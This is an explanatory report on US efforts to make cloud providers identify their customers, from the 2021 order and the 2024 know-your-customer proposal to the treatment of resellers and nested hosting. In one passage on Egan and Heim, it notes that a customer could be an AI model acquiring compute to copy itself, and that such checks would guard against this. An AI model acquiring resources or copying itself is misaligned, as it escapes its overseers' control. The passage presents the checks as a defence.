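# US rules that enlist cloud providers to control access to computing power, from the 2024 know-your-customer proposal to the AI Diffusion Rule and its replacement

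## How cloud computing is resold, and why export law did not cover it

Cloud computing is the business of renting out computers over the internet. Since 2021 the US government has tried several times to make cloud providers identify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed a customer identification rule in January 2024, issued the much broader AI Diffusion Rule on AI chips in January 2025, abandoned it that May, and put a rule on remote access to advanced chips into force in November 2026. The 2021 effort mainly concerned foreign hackers who rent American servers, while the later ones mostly concern China. Chinese companies have needed a US licence to buy the most powerful AI chips since October 2022, but for years those that could not get one could rent the same chips from someone who already owned them.

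Villasenor (2011), in *Addressing Export Control in the Age of Cloud Computing*, described the cloud as access to shared and often physically dispersed computing resources. This includes email read in a browser, where the provider chooses the program. It also includes infrastructure as a service (IaaS), where the customer rents processing, storage or networks and chooses what software to run on them. Three IaaS customers could receive the same invoice while one hosts a shop's website, another trains an AI model and a third probes strangers' networks for weaknesses.

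### From the chip to its user

A chip passes through several firms before anyone computes on it, and each firm usually knows little about anyone beyond its own buyer.

| Firm | What it supplies | What it normally knows about the next firm |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | The processor | The server maker's name and order; for large orders, often the intended site |
| Server maker | Chips built into working servers | The buyer and the delivery address |
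| Data-centre owner | Building, power and cooling | The tenant's name, its lease and how much electricity it draws |
| Cloud operator (A) | Time on the servers | B's account, payments and hours of use |
| Reseller (B) | Capacity rented from A | C's contract and payments |
| Second reseller (C) | Capacity rented from B | What D typed into a sign-up form, and a means of payment |
| Customer (D) | Nothing; it runs the software | |

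One company often appears in several of these rows. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own data centres and operate the clouds inside them, while many smaller operators put their own servers in someone else's building.

The last four rows can serve as a running example. Provider A owns a hall of AI servers. B rents a thousand chips from A on a yearly contract, C rents fifty of those from B by the month, and D rents eight from C for a weekend. In this arrangement, called nested hosting, a host runs on capacity rented from another host, so several firms stand between the machine's owner and its user.

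Some resellers handle only the sale and billing, and the customer still opens an account with the cloud operator, which therefore has the customer's name. In the A-B-C-D case, however, B rents the machines outright, divides them up and hands out logins, so A's records show a single customer, B. A can see that its machines are busy, how much data moves in and out, and which network addresses connect to them, but an address may belong to C's gateway or to a relay hired by D to disguise D's location.

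A physically controls the machines and could cut D off within minutes, but has never heard of D. C has a name for D, possibly a false one, but owns no machines. If A gets a complaint about something D did, it can ask B, who can ask C, or it can suspend B's account, which would also cut off every other customer who rents through B.

### Emergency powers and export control

The US government has two bodies of law with which it can intervene in this chain, and they take hold of different things.

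The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president, after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad, regulate or forbid dealings between foreigners and anyone under US jurisdiction. Most US sanctions, which the Treasury Department administers, rest on this law. Because the law governs people's dealings, including services, it can apply even when nothing crosses a border. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2012) told clients that the Treasury was likely concerned with keeping US providers from supplying cloud computing to blocked persons, or to anyone in certain countries, such as Syria. The power can cover any rented server, however ordinary its chips, but it is limited by jurisdiction. If A is American and B and C are foreign firms with no US presence, an order can bind A directly, but it affects B and C mainly through the terms A writes into its contracts.

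Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which apply to "items", meaning goods, software and technology. An item can remain subject to the EAR after it leaves the United States. BIS also claims jurisdiction over certain foreign-made products made with US technology, or in factories that depend on it. That jurisdiction is very important for AI chips, since Nvidia designs its chips in California and has most of them made in Taiwan.

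For an item that is subject to the EAR, three kinds of event can require a licence.

- An **export**, under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), is an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country also counts, as a "deemed export".
- A **re-export**, under BIS's *§ 734.14 Reexport* (2016), is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another.
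- An **in-country transfer**, under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), is a change in the end use or end user of an item within the same foreign country.

Suppose A is a Malaysian company. When an American distributor ships servers to A, that is an export. If A then sells them to a firm in Thailand, that is a re-export, and if A sells them to another firm in Kuala Lumpur, that is an in-country transfer. A is answerable to BIS for both kinds of sale, even though no American takes part in either. Export control appeals to regulators who want to influence foreign data centres because it covers sales like these.

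Licence requirements depend on the item, the destination, the parties and the use. BIS sorts countries into groups, the most relevant here being Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The chip rules name Macau separately. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement for advanced chips to buyers anywhere in the world if they or their ultimate parent had headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese firm could no longer avoid the control by ordering through its Singapore subsidiary. BIS reviewed applications to supply these buyers with a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this policy for certain chips bound for China and Macau, moving them to case-by-case review.

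Export law also includes end-use controls, which require a licence because of what someone will do with an item, even where the destination alone would not. These controls generally depend on "knowledge", which BIS defines to include awareness of a high probability as well as certainty. How hard a seller must look is a matter of judgement. In the 2023 rule, BIS told exporters to evaluate the information they receive in the normal course of business and to investigate further when something looks wrong. It did not expect them to collect a signed statement from every computer user in China.

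### How BIS measures a chip

To decide which chips count as advanced, BIS uses a figure called total processing performance (TPP). The definition in the 2023 rule is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. In a multiply-accumulate, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. AI models mostly multiply matrices, which means repeating this step an enormous number of times. The 2 is there because a multiply-accumulate is two arithmetic operations and chip makers count it as two on their data sheets, as *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process,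 so without this factor a maker could raise or lower a chip's score just by choosing which format to quote.

Take the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that is still in wide use. For the SXM version, the one built for large servers, NVIDIA lists 3,958 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips zeros when at least two of every four values are zero. BIS counts only dense performance, without the shortcut, and the documentation of the Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* cluster confirms that the dense values are half those listed. This leaves 1,979 trillion. The data sheet has already counted each multiply-accumulate as two, so the only step left is to multiply by the bit length:

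1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP.

At 16 bits the chip runs at half the speed on numbers twice as long, so the result is again 15,832. At 64 bits it performs only 67 trillion operations per second, which gives 4,288. When the results differ between formats, the highest one counts.

The main threshold in the 2023 rule was a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP was more than three times that. The rule also covered chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if they had enough performance per square millimetre of silicon. TPP can be added across chips, so regulators can use the same unit for one chip and for a whole data centre. Under the EAR's instructions for licence applications, in CustomsMobile's copy, applicants add up the TPP of every chip in the order, which comes to 126,656 for a server with eight H100s.

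### Why renting was not exporting

None of this addresses the case where a customer abroad uses the chip remotely. BIS considered that case in a January 2009 advisory opinion, a letter to a company that had asked how the EAR applied to "grid and cloud computing". The company had told BIS that a provider does not see the application its customer runs.

BIS answered that selling computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Sending the customer controlled software or a non-public technical manual would still be an export. But the computing itself was a service, and the EAR's licensing rules center on items. BIS therefore wrote that a provider need not ask about a customer's nationality. The provider also did not become the exporter of the results when a foreign user took them home.

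The letter contained two exceptions. One part of the EAR restricts what US persons may do, even when no item is involved. Under it, a provider would need a licence if it knew that its service would directly assist missile work in certain countries or chemical or biological weapons work anywhere. BIS also reminded the company that the Treasury might use emergency powers to require a licence to serve particular places or people.

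A less noticed answer in the same letter shows that BIS had a precedent for controlling remote use. Some computers had gone abroad under a licence exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, either in person or "computationally". The company argued that this restriction could not work in a cloud, where software assigns each job to whichever machine is free. BIS agreed that it would not apply where nobody could tell which machine a user was on. That reasoning fits a modern AI cluster rather poorly, because a customer who rents a thousand chips for a month generally gets a fixed and identifiable set.

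BIS extended the 2009 reasoning from chips to software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing on a technology law blog, counts as its third on cloud computing. BIS found that no software is exported when a foreign customer sends data to a program on a US server and gets the results back without downloading the program. Lawyers came to read the two letters together as a general position that remote access is not export. The letters were a weak basis for a whole industry to rely on, because each was a reply to one company from the director of a BIS division, and the 2009 letter warned that different facts might bring different obligations. The 2009 letter also described a service that stored data and ran "pre-determined programs", four years before deep learning took off.

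BIS did not stretch the definition of an in-country transfer to cover tenants. The term means any change of end user, and a new tenant on a server might look like a new end user. BIS has read the term broadly elsewhere, holding in the 2023 rule that sending an item to a repair shop in the same country counts as a transfer. But unlike D, a repair shop takes delivery of the item.

Suppose that D in the running example is an AI company with its headquarters in Beijing, and that A bought its H100s lawfully for a data centre in Malaysia. D would have needed a licence to buy even one of those chips, and BIS would presumably have refused it. D could still rent all of them. It could have signed a contract directly with A, without going through B and C, provided that no sanctions applied and A knew of no weapons work. Nested hosting becomes a way around the law only once the law gives A a reason to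 care who D is.

BIS knew of the problem by October 2023. A member of the public had written that Chinese computing jobs could move to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States. BIS replied that it was "also concerned" and was considering a regulatory response. It asked cloud providers how they would recognise a customer who was developing a large AI model. That was hard for them to answer if, on the account BIS had accepted in 2009, they could not see what their customers ran. Sheppard Mullin's *Throwing Away the Toaster* (National Law Review, 2025) took BIS's reply as a sign that the chip controls did not cover IaaS, and concluded that chips already lawfully obtained could be used for AI development in China. The position held until November 2026, when the new rule on remote access materially narrowed the old carve-out without entirely overturning it, according to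 Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

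## The 2021 order and the January 2024 proposal to identify foreign customers

President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 13984, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Federal Register, 2021), in response to foreign hackers who rented servers from American companies, attacked from them, wiped them, and rented others elsewhere before investigators had the legal papers to see the account records. He added that foreign resellers of American capacity made it easier for the hackers to avoid detection.

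Trump signed the order on 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term. Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021) reported that it was widely seen as a response to the SolarWinds campaign, in which hackers infected SolarWinds software and targeted government agencies, among others. On the day of the signing, Robert O'Brien (2021), then the national security adviser, claimed that abuse of rented American infrastructure had played a role in every cyber incident of the previous four years. He gave no figures, and it is hard to believe that this was true of every incident.

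The order rests on the emergency powers described above and builds on an emergency over malicious cyber activity that dated from April 2015. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to propose rules under which American IaaS providers would verify the identity of any foreign person with an account. It also set a minimum for the records they would keep:

- the customer's name, national identification number and address
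- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone details
- the internet address behind each log-in, with its date and time.

The rules had to cover "sub-lessees" as well as lessees, so the drafters evidently expected some customers to lease computing power on to others. The secretary of commerce could exempt providers that followed good security practice, and would gain the power to bar particular foreigners, or everyone in a particular country, from American cloud services.

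### The questions Commerce asked in 2021

The 180 days ran out in July 2021, under President Joe Biden. That September, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2021) put a list of questions to the public, as agencies sometimes do before they draft a rule. Several pointed to problems with the plan. Commerce asked whether providers could check foreign customers without having to check everyone, and whether they knew who was using capacity that their customers had resold. It acknowledged that hackers could often obtain false names and government documents, and asked whether it should emphasize monitoring accounts over time more than checks at sign-up.

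Commerce looked to banking rules as a model. It asked how its own rules should differ from the Treasury's rules on how banks check their customers, and from the Treasury's "311" special measures, which let the Treasury restrict American banks' dealings with a foreign bank or country it considers a money-laundering concern.

The U.S. Department of Commerce received twenty-one replies, which it later summarized in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). According to that summary, providers had no uniform practice at sign-up, but they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Many respondents supported a duty to keep records. Some thought any rule would fail because hackers could get around identity checks. Respondents also disagreed about exemptions. Many hoped that good security practices would spare a provider the cost of compliance, while others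 thought any exemption would defeat the purpose of the order.

One of the more sceptical replies was ITIF's *Comments to the U.S. Commerce Department on Deterring Malicious Cyber-Enabled Threats* (2021). ITIF, a technology policy think tank, argued that a provider can't tell which customers are foreign unless domestic customers also prove who they are, since a foreigner could otherwise claim to be American. Providers would have to examine identity papers and company registrations from all over the world, remotely and in many languages. The people the government most wanted to find would lie, using stolen cards, shell companies, or accounts bought from someone who had already passed verification.

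ITIF was right that Americans would have to answer questions too, as the 2024 proposal shows. Its argument about liars is less conclusive, because a convincing false identity takes money and effort, and a hacker who changes servers often would need a supply of them. Neither ITIF nor Commerce had data on how much this would slow a determined hacker down.

### The case for checking AI customers

The order produced no proposal for the next two years, but the October 2022 chip controls gave people a different reason to care who was renting computing power. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require providers to identify customers who rent enough computing power to train a frontier model (a highly capable general-purpose model that could have dangerous capabilities).

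They were writing partly about the gap in export law described in the previous section, but they opposed a general ban on renting to Chinese customers. They argued that a ban would reduce American providers' market share and push China towards its own technology. They also thought that renting gave the government more control than selling. Nobody can recall a chip or see what it is doing once it has gone abroad, but a provider can cut off a rented chip at any time and knows how many hours each customer has used, because it bills by the hour.

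To apply Egan and Heim's threshold, a provider can multiply chip-hours by the speed of the chip. This gives an upper estimate of how many operations a customer has performed, without looking at the customer's data or code. They suggested starting at about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, which they estimated cost around $50 million to train. Only a handful of models would have reached that level. Providers would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold and complete their checks before a customer crossed it.

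The checks would require much more than a name and a credit card. Egan and Heim listed proof of incorporation, directors, board members and owners, the general purpose of the computing, and the details of anyone to whom the customer sublets. Providers would also report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. That profile might include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more computing power than current leading models need. In a footnote, they mentioned that a customer could also be an AI model trying to acquire computing power for itself, for example to copy itself. Checking that every customer is a legitimate legal entity would be a safeguard against this.

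Egan and Heim's comparison with banking is useful mostly because it shows how reporting rules can fail. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people began splitting their deposits to stay below that amount, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could likewise split a project among several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim thought providers could share information to catch this, though competition law might restrict such sharing. Banks also largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports.

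Egan and Heim acknowledged weaknesses in the scheme. Training a model and running a finished one can both take a lot of computing power, and a provider cannot always tell which a customer is doing. Some dangerous models, such as specialised ones for chemistry, need so little computation that they would fall below any sensible threshold. Egan and Heim still saw a chance to combine their idea with the unfinished implementation of Order 13984. Providers would run a light identity check on every IaaS customer and a full check on the few above the threshold.

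### What Order 14110 added

Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI, issued on 30 October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023), used the same emergency powers as Trump's order and was again justified by the threat of hacking. It directed Commerce to propose, within 90 days, a rule requiring American IaaS providers to report every foreign person who used their machines to train a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. The providers would also have to require their foreign resellers to check customers' identities and report such training.

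Biden set an interim test for which models were large enough. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations on a cluster of machines in a single data centre, with network connections of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second.

An H100, the Nvidia chip from the previous section, performs at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it takes around 101,000 of them to reach 10²⁰ operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or eleven and a half days, though in practice it would take longer. In the running example, B rents a thousand H100s for a year. Even if they ran nonstop at full speed, they would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of 10²⁶. D's eight chips could perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ operations over a weekend, less than 1/70,000 of 10²⁶.

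Commerce published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024, two and a half years after the deadline in Trump's 2021 order and within a day of the deadline for the AI reporting rules in Biden's Order 14110. It was the first proposed rule to implement Order 14110, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued*. Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

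### Which companies and services the proposal covered

BIS, the bureau that runs export controls, based the proposal on emergency powers rather than export control law. The proposal therefore had the broad reach over servers and the jurisdictional limits that come with those powers. Its rules would have gone into a part of the Commerce Department's regulations separate from the export controls.

The proposal defined a "U.S. IaaS provider" as any U.S. person that offers an IaaS product. "U.S. person" covered citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under American law, and anyone located in the United States. It included an American company's foreign branches but not its foreign subsidiaries. If an American provider ran its Dublin data centre as a branch, which is legally part of the same company, the branch would have to check its customers, but an Irish subsidiary selling time on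 its own servers would not. Respondents in 2021 had asked for foreign subsidiaries to be excluded, arguing that the order was about threats from American products. The exclusion also gave providers an obvious way to avoid the checks abroad, by operating through subsidiaries.

The proposal covered providers of any size and products at any price, including free trials. It applied whether a customer rented part of a shared machine or a whole one. The U.S. Department of Commerce counted about 25 direct providers, with four large companies dominating the market, but it declined to exempt small firms as a class because a hacker could attack just as well from a small provider's servers.

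The definition of an IaaS product becomes less clear at the edges. The rule text keeps to the usual meaning, in which customers run software of their own choice. In its explanation, Commerce stretched this to include:

- **content delivery networks**, which keep copies of a website on servers close to its readers
- **proxy services**, which pass traffic along so that it appears to come from the proxy
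- **domain name resolution**, which looks up the numerical address behind a website's name.

Commerce reasoned that in each case the customer gets access to hardware that somebody else controls. Including proxies is understandable because they help hackers hide. But the same reasoning would cover webmail, and someone who sends traffic through a proxy does not normally install software on it. Commerce excluded domain name registration because a registrar only records who holds a name and supplies no computing. It asked for comments on where to draw the line, which this part of the definition left unclear.

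### A customer signs up

Suppose a small software company in Lisbon applies directly to an American cloud provider with servers in Virginia. Under the proposal, the provider would already have a written customer identification program (CIP) that sets out how it handles such applicants.

A would first have to ask every applicant, including D, whether they are American, and use "reasonable due diligence" on those who say they are. The proposal is inconsistent about how much information American applicants must provide. Commerce's explanation says that providers would collect the full set of data from everyone and verify only foreigners, but the rule text requires the full set only for foreigners. On either reading, American customers would have to give A some basis for believing that they were American. If the customer and all the owners were U.S. persons, the rest of the rule would not apply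 to the account.

D answers that it is Portuguese. A then needs the following, in principle before it opens the account:

- D's business name, and any other names it trades under
- its principal place of business, the country under whose law it exists, and the places from which it will use the servers
- the names of its beneficial owners
- how it will pay and from what source, down to a card number or the identifier of a cryptocurrency wallet
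- an email address and a telephone number
- the internet addresses from which D uses or administers the account, with the date and time of each access.

A can collect most of the log-in records only after D has started work. The proposal omits the national identification number, which was on the list in Trump's 2021 order, because Commerce had concluded from the 2021 replies that verifying such numbers would be unduly burdensome and was unnecessary for establishing someone's identity.

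A beneficial owner is an individual who owns or controls at least 25 percent of the customer, or who exercises "substantial control" over it. Suppose D's founder holds 40 percent, a partner holds 25 percent, and two friends hold 17.5 percent each. The founder and the partner are beneficial owners, but the friends are not unless they exercise substantial control. A hired managing director with no shares might also qualify, but Commerce had not settled what substantial control meant and asked for comments on it. If five people owned 20 percent each, none of them would qualify through their shares alone.

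The test also matters for companies that are American on paper. A shell company registered in Delaware is a U.S. person, but if a foreigner owns a quarter of it, the cloud provider has to identify that foreigner and verify their identity. The 25 percent figure matches the one in the Treasury's company ownership rule, which Egan and Heim quoted in 2023. The Treasury's rule covers people who own or control a company "directly or indirectly", but Commerce's definition lacks those words. They would have been useful where a holding company owns the shell company and someone else owns the holding company, although "controls" may be broad enough to cover that case.

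A must then verify what D has told it, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows D's true identity. Depending on its own assessment of the risk, A can use documents, other methods such as looking D up in a company register, or both. The documents might be a scan of D's registration and copies of its two owners' passports. Commerce estimated that collecting, checking and recording all this would take a provider's employee twenty minutes on average. That seems plausible for an honest company with its papers in order, but optimistic for a customer with several layers of owners.

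If A cannot verify D, its program has to specify when A will refuse or close the account and what D may do in the meantime, such as using the account under restrictions or closer monitoring. Allowing this use seems to conflict with the requirement to verify customers before opening an account, and Commerce asked whether it should allow early access at all. Early access matters because a hacker who needs a server for three days may finish before A decides that the passport is fake.

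Once D is a customer, A's program must require D to report any new beneficial owner, and A must recheck its information periodically. A must keep D's file for at least two years after the account closes or D last uses it, protect the file, and limit which employees can see it. A would not routinely send D's name to the government. The requirements were meant to ensure that investigators who traced an attack to one of A's servers could get a usable record through a legal request.

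Even a record of a false identity might help investigators. If D was really a hacker with a stolen passport, the file would still contain payment details and log-in addresses, some of which might lead to other accounts. But investigators would get the file only after the attack. The proposal also did not create a shared register of rejected customers. A could pass threat information to other providers but did not have to, and a hacker whom A had turned away could try a competitor the same day.

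### What providers would owe Commerce

Each provider would have to certify its CIP to Commerce and recertify it every year. Commerce expected to require compliance within one year of publishing a final rule. A new provider would have to certify before taking its first foreign customer.

On the proposed certification form, a provider would describe how it verified foreign customers' identities and how it detected malicious activity and large AI training runs. It would state how many customers it had and list its foreign resellers, whose own programs it would also have to certify. It would report how many foreign accounts it had not verified, what it was doing about each, and when it would cut the customer off. Commerce could demand a copy of the written program within ten days, point out defects, or ask for an audit. This would let Commerce monitor the checks without receiving the customer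 list.

A provider could apply for an exemption from these requirements if it ran what Commerce called an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. The provider would list red flags, such as suspicious identity papers or unusual account activity, and watch for them. It would respond to any it found, for example by questioning the customer, suspending the account or notifying the police. The board or a senior manager would have to approve the program. When deciding whether to grant an exemption, the secretary would also consider whether the provider cooperated voluntarily with police investigations and whether it had joined a consortium for sharing data on abuse. The secretary could revoke an exemption at any time.

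This was close to the idea in Commerce's 2021 question about watching accounts over time. It may well work better against hackers than checking identities, because an attack on somebody else's network looks abnormal even if the attacker signed up with a stolen passport. But it would do little to show which foreign companies were renting AI chips. A Chinese developer training a model raises no red flags of this kind, so an exempt provider could have gone on serving it without verifying its owners. That makes the report on AI training important, because the exemption did not cover it and every provider would still have had to file it.

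### Special measures and penalties

Identity checks only record who a customer is. To keep someone out, the secretary would use one of two "special measures" from Trump's order. The first applied to a foreign person with a pattern of obtaining American IaaS for malicious cyber activity, or of offering American IaaS that others used for it. The secretary could forbid American providers to open or keep accounts for that person, or set conditions on those accounts. The second applied to a foreign jurisdiction where a significant number of people were doing either of these things, and it could affect anyone located there.

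Before choosing a measure, the secretary would have to consult the secretaries of state, defense and the treasury, among others, and consider the harm to American providers and to legitimate business in the country concerned. If the measure targeted a country, the secretary would also consider whether the country had a legal assistance treaty with the United States and whether American investigators had obtained information there. A measure would lapse after 365 days unless the secretary extended it.

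The U.S. Department of Commerce gave conflicting accounts of how soon a measure would take effect. According to the proposal's explanation, it would take effect 30 days after publication. Under the rule text, the secretary would impose it immediately, but providers would not have to act for 180 days. Trump's order also contained a 180-day delay, but counted it from the publication of the final regulations, so the delay in the rule text may be a drafting mistake. Such a mistake would have been serious, because even 30 days' public notice is very long for hackers who replace their servers within days. The measures would make more sense against a foreign reseller with a business to lose.

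The emergency powers law set the penalties. A provider that failed to run a program, missed a certification or made a false statement to Commerce could face a civil penalty of up to $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The fixed amount would be the maximum for a cheap virtual server, while the maximum for a $50 million training run would be $100 million. Wilful violations were crimes, with fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

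### The report on AI training

Under the last major part of the proposal, a provider would have to report to Commerce when it had "knowledge" of a transaction that resulted, or could result, in a foreign person training a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. The report would be due within 15 days of the transaction or of the provider learning about it. The provider would not need a licence or have to wait for Commerce to respond, and the duty would be the same whether the customer came from Britain or China.

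The report would identify the customer in much the same detail as the sign-up file. It would also give the training run's estimated number of operations, expected start and end dates, and main type of AI chip. Commerce wanted to know how the customer would protect the finished model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds and that someone would have to steal to copy it. The report would also have to list any security incident in the past four years involving unauthorised access to weights or source code. The provider would have to ask the customer for most of this information because its own records would not contain it.

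Commerce gave four examples of transactions that would count:

| Situation | Why the provider must report |
|---|---|
| A foreign company agrees to train a qualifying model on an American provider's machines | The agreement itself is enough |
| An American company invests in a foreign one, partly in the form of computing credits | The investor has reason to believe that the foreign company will spend the credits on such a model |
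| An American company is training a smaller model for a foreign client, and partway through it becomes clear that the model will qualify | The transaction becomes reportable at that point |
| An American company trains a qualifying model for a foreign client on its own machines, in a building that belongs to someone else | The company doing the training must report, and the owner of the building need not |

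The example of computing credits matters because cloud companies were investing in AI developers by giving them credits, and these deals might never have gone through the ordinary sales process.

Much would have depended on what counted as a provider's knowledge. The proposal used the definition from export law, under which a provider could not escape responsibility for knowing something by deliberately avoiding the facts. But BIS had accepted in 2009 that providers do not see what their customers run. The proposal did not require them to start reading customers' code, although the certification form included a question about the tools they used to detect large training runs. Without the customer's help, a provider would probably have had no better evidence than what Egan and Heim had pointed to, chip-hours and how the chips are networked, which shows a job's scale much better than its purpose.

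Commerce left the technical threshold open. The rule text describes a model that could help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving up passwords, or spreading disinformation. Nobody can measure these capabilities before the model exists, so a provider needs something it can check beforehand, such as the amount of computation. Commerce accepted this and suggested that the technical conditions might include a threshold for the computing power used in training, but it did not propose a number. It would publish the conditions later in an interpretive rule and update them as the technology changed.

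Commerce cited the speed of progress in AI and Biden's instruction to revise the conditions as necessary. This was reasonable, because a fixed number of operations becomes outdated as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. Egan and Heim had also wanted a threshold that the government would review regularly. An agency can generally change an interpretive rule without new public comment, which makes updates quick. But leaving the threshold out of the proposal meant that the public had to comment on the reporting duty without knowing whether it would apply to a few foreign companies or hundreds. The best available guide was Biden's interim figure of 10²⁶ operations, which Commerce had not included in the proposal.

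## How far the 2024 proposal followed resellers and nested hosting

The identity checks described so far would give a provider only the reseller's name if its customer rented the machines to others, so Commerce included resale rules in the 2024 proposal. It treated American and foreign resellers differently because it could regulate American firms directly but had to reach most foreign ones through their suppliers.

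In the running example, suppose that A is an American provider with servers in Virginia and that D, the eventual user, is foreign. B and C are the resellers between them.

### American resellers

If B is American, it also counts as a U.S. IaaS provider and would have had the same duties as A, including maintaining a customer identification program (CIP). The U.S. Department of Commerce would have let a firm that only resells adopt its supplier's CIP, if the supplier agreed, so that it didn't have to write its own. B would still have had to find out whether C was foreign and check C's documents.

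Commerce's explanation of the proposed rule and the rule's text differ on when a cloud provider would have to verify an American reseller. Under the explanation, the provider can skip verifying an American customer unless that customer resells part of the account to a foreigner. The text has no such condition and exempts any account "opened for use by" a U.S. person, though one could argue that this doesn't cover a reseller, because a reseller opens its account for other people's use.

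Commerce did not know how many American companies resold IaaS. It added the 1,812 telecommunications resellers in census data for 2020 to its count of direct providers and used the total as an upper limit. It acknowledged that most of the telecommunications resellers probably did not resell IaaS.

### Foreign resellers

If B is foreign, A becomes responsible for seeing that B checks its customers. The proposal would have worked like this:

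1. Before supplying B, A notifies Commerce about B's CIP.
2. A requires B to maintain and use a written CIP that meets broadly the same standard as A's own, including checks on beneficial owners.
3. Every year, A collects the information for B's certification form and sends it to Commerce. It can send the forms of all its foreign resellers together.
4. A keeps a copy of B's program and hands it over within ten days if Commerce asks.
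5. If A receives evidence that B is not running its program, or is not making a good-faith effort to keep hackers off the machines, A takes steps to close B's account and reports any suspected hacking to the authorities.
6. A ends the relationship within 30 days if it knows that B has not fixed the problem.

The proposal does not make clear when the 30 days would start. In its explanation, Commerce said A would end the relationship within 30 days of receiving the evidence, and did not mention a chance for B to fix the problem. Under the rule text, A would have to end the relationship if it knew B had failed to fix the problem, but B has no deadline for fixing it. A could therefore give B two months, learn that nothing had changed, and arguably still have 30 days left. A would also have to end the relationship if continuing it "otherwise increases the risk" of misuse, whether or not B had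 fixed anything.

Termination would be a serious threat to B, whose business depends on A's machines. It would also be a drastic step for A, which would lose the income from a thousand chips and cut off all of B's honest customers. Commerce asked for comments on the contractual difficulties, which could arise if, for example, A had promised B a year's supply.

Some of the proposal's wording would have made it easier for B to do less than A. One provision includes periodic rechecks of customers in a foreign reseller's program, but two others omit them. The two-year recordkeeping rule names only U.S. providers, so B could have argued that it could delete D's or C's file much sooner, perhaps before investigators asked for it.

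Foreign resellers would also have to report AI training runs. B would have 15 days to tell A about a qualifying run, and A would have to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. B's 15 days could start when B learned what its customer was doing, but A's 30 days always started with the transaction, so if B found out 40 days after the transaction, A would already be late. If B failed to report, A would first ask it for an explanation and evidence of compliance. If that did not work, A would suspend B's supply until B gave adequate assurances.

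A provider could avoid some of this work by applying for an exemption for a foreign reseller that had its own abuse deterrence program. Commerce did not know how many resellers the proposal would affect, because only the providers had that information. It assumed that about half of American providers had at least one reseller, and that each of these providers would need around three weeks of a manager's time to teach its resellers the rules.

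The law firm DWT told clients that enforcement against foreign resellers rested "squarely with the U.S. IaaS provider" and that the federal government had no direct mechanism. This is right for almost all purposes. A US provider that kept dealing with a reseller that had no working customer identification program would break the rule, and the provider would pay the penalty. But the proposal also prohibited anyone from making a false statement to Commerce "indirectly through any other person", which could cover a foreign reseller that lied on the form it gave to its US provider. Commerce might have had trouble collecting a fine from a reseller with no American assets. It could more easily have used one of the special measures to bar the reseller from American clouds, but only if hackers had been using the reseller's service.

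### Whether anyone would have to identify D

B would have to identify C, because C signs a contract with B. B's file would contain C's name, owners, payment details and log-in addresses. Any duty to identify D would depend on whether C was also a "foreign reseller", a term Commerce did not define consistently.

The proposal's introductory discussion describes a foreign reseller as a foreign person who has an account "with a U.S. IaaS provider" and uses it to supply others. If B is foreign, C has no such account and is only B's customer. The proposal defines a customer as someone who contracts with a provider for an account. D's contract is with C, so D is not B's customer, and under this definition nobody has to identify D.

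The rule text omits the words "with a U.S. IaaS provider". It defines a foreign reseller as any foreign person who has an IaaS account in order to supply IaaS, in whole or in part, to a third party. An account is a formal business relationship for supplying IaaS in which transaction details are recorded, and C has one with B. The machines are still a "U.S. IaaS product" because an American company owns them and runs them in Virginia. C therefore fits the definition, and A would have to ensure that C had a CIP and used it to identify D.

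Other parts of the rule text somewhat support this wider definition. A's duties arise when it would "contract with, enable, or otherwise allow" foreign resellers to resell its products, and the last few words would add little if only A's own contract partners counted. B would also use the same certification form as A, which includes a list of foreign resellers, and B would have nobody to list unless its own customers could be foreign resellers. However, Commerce may just have reused the form without considering this.

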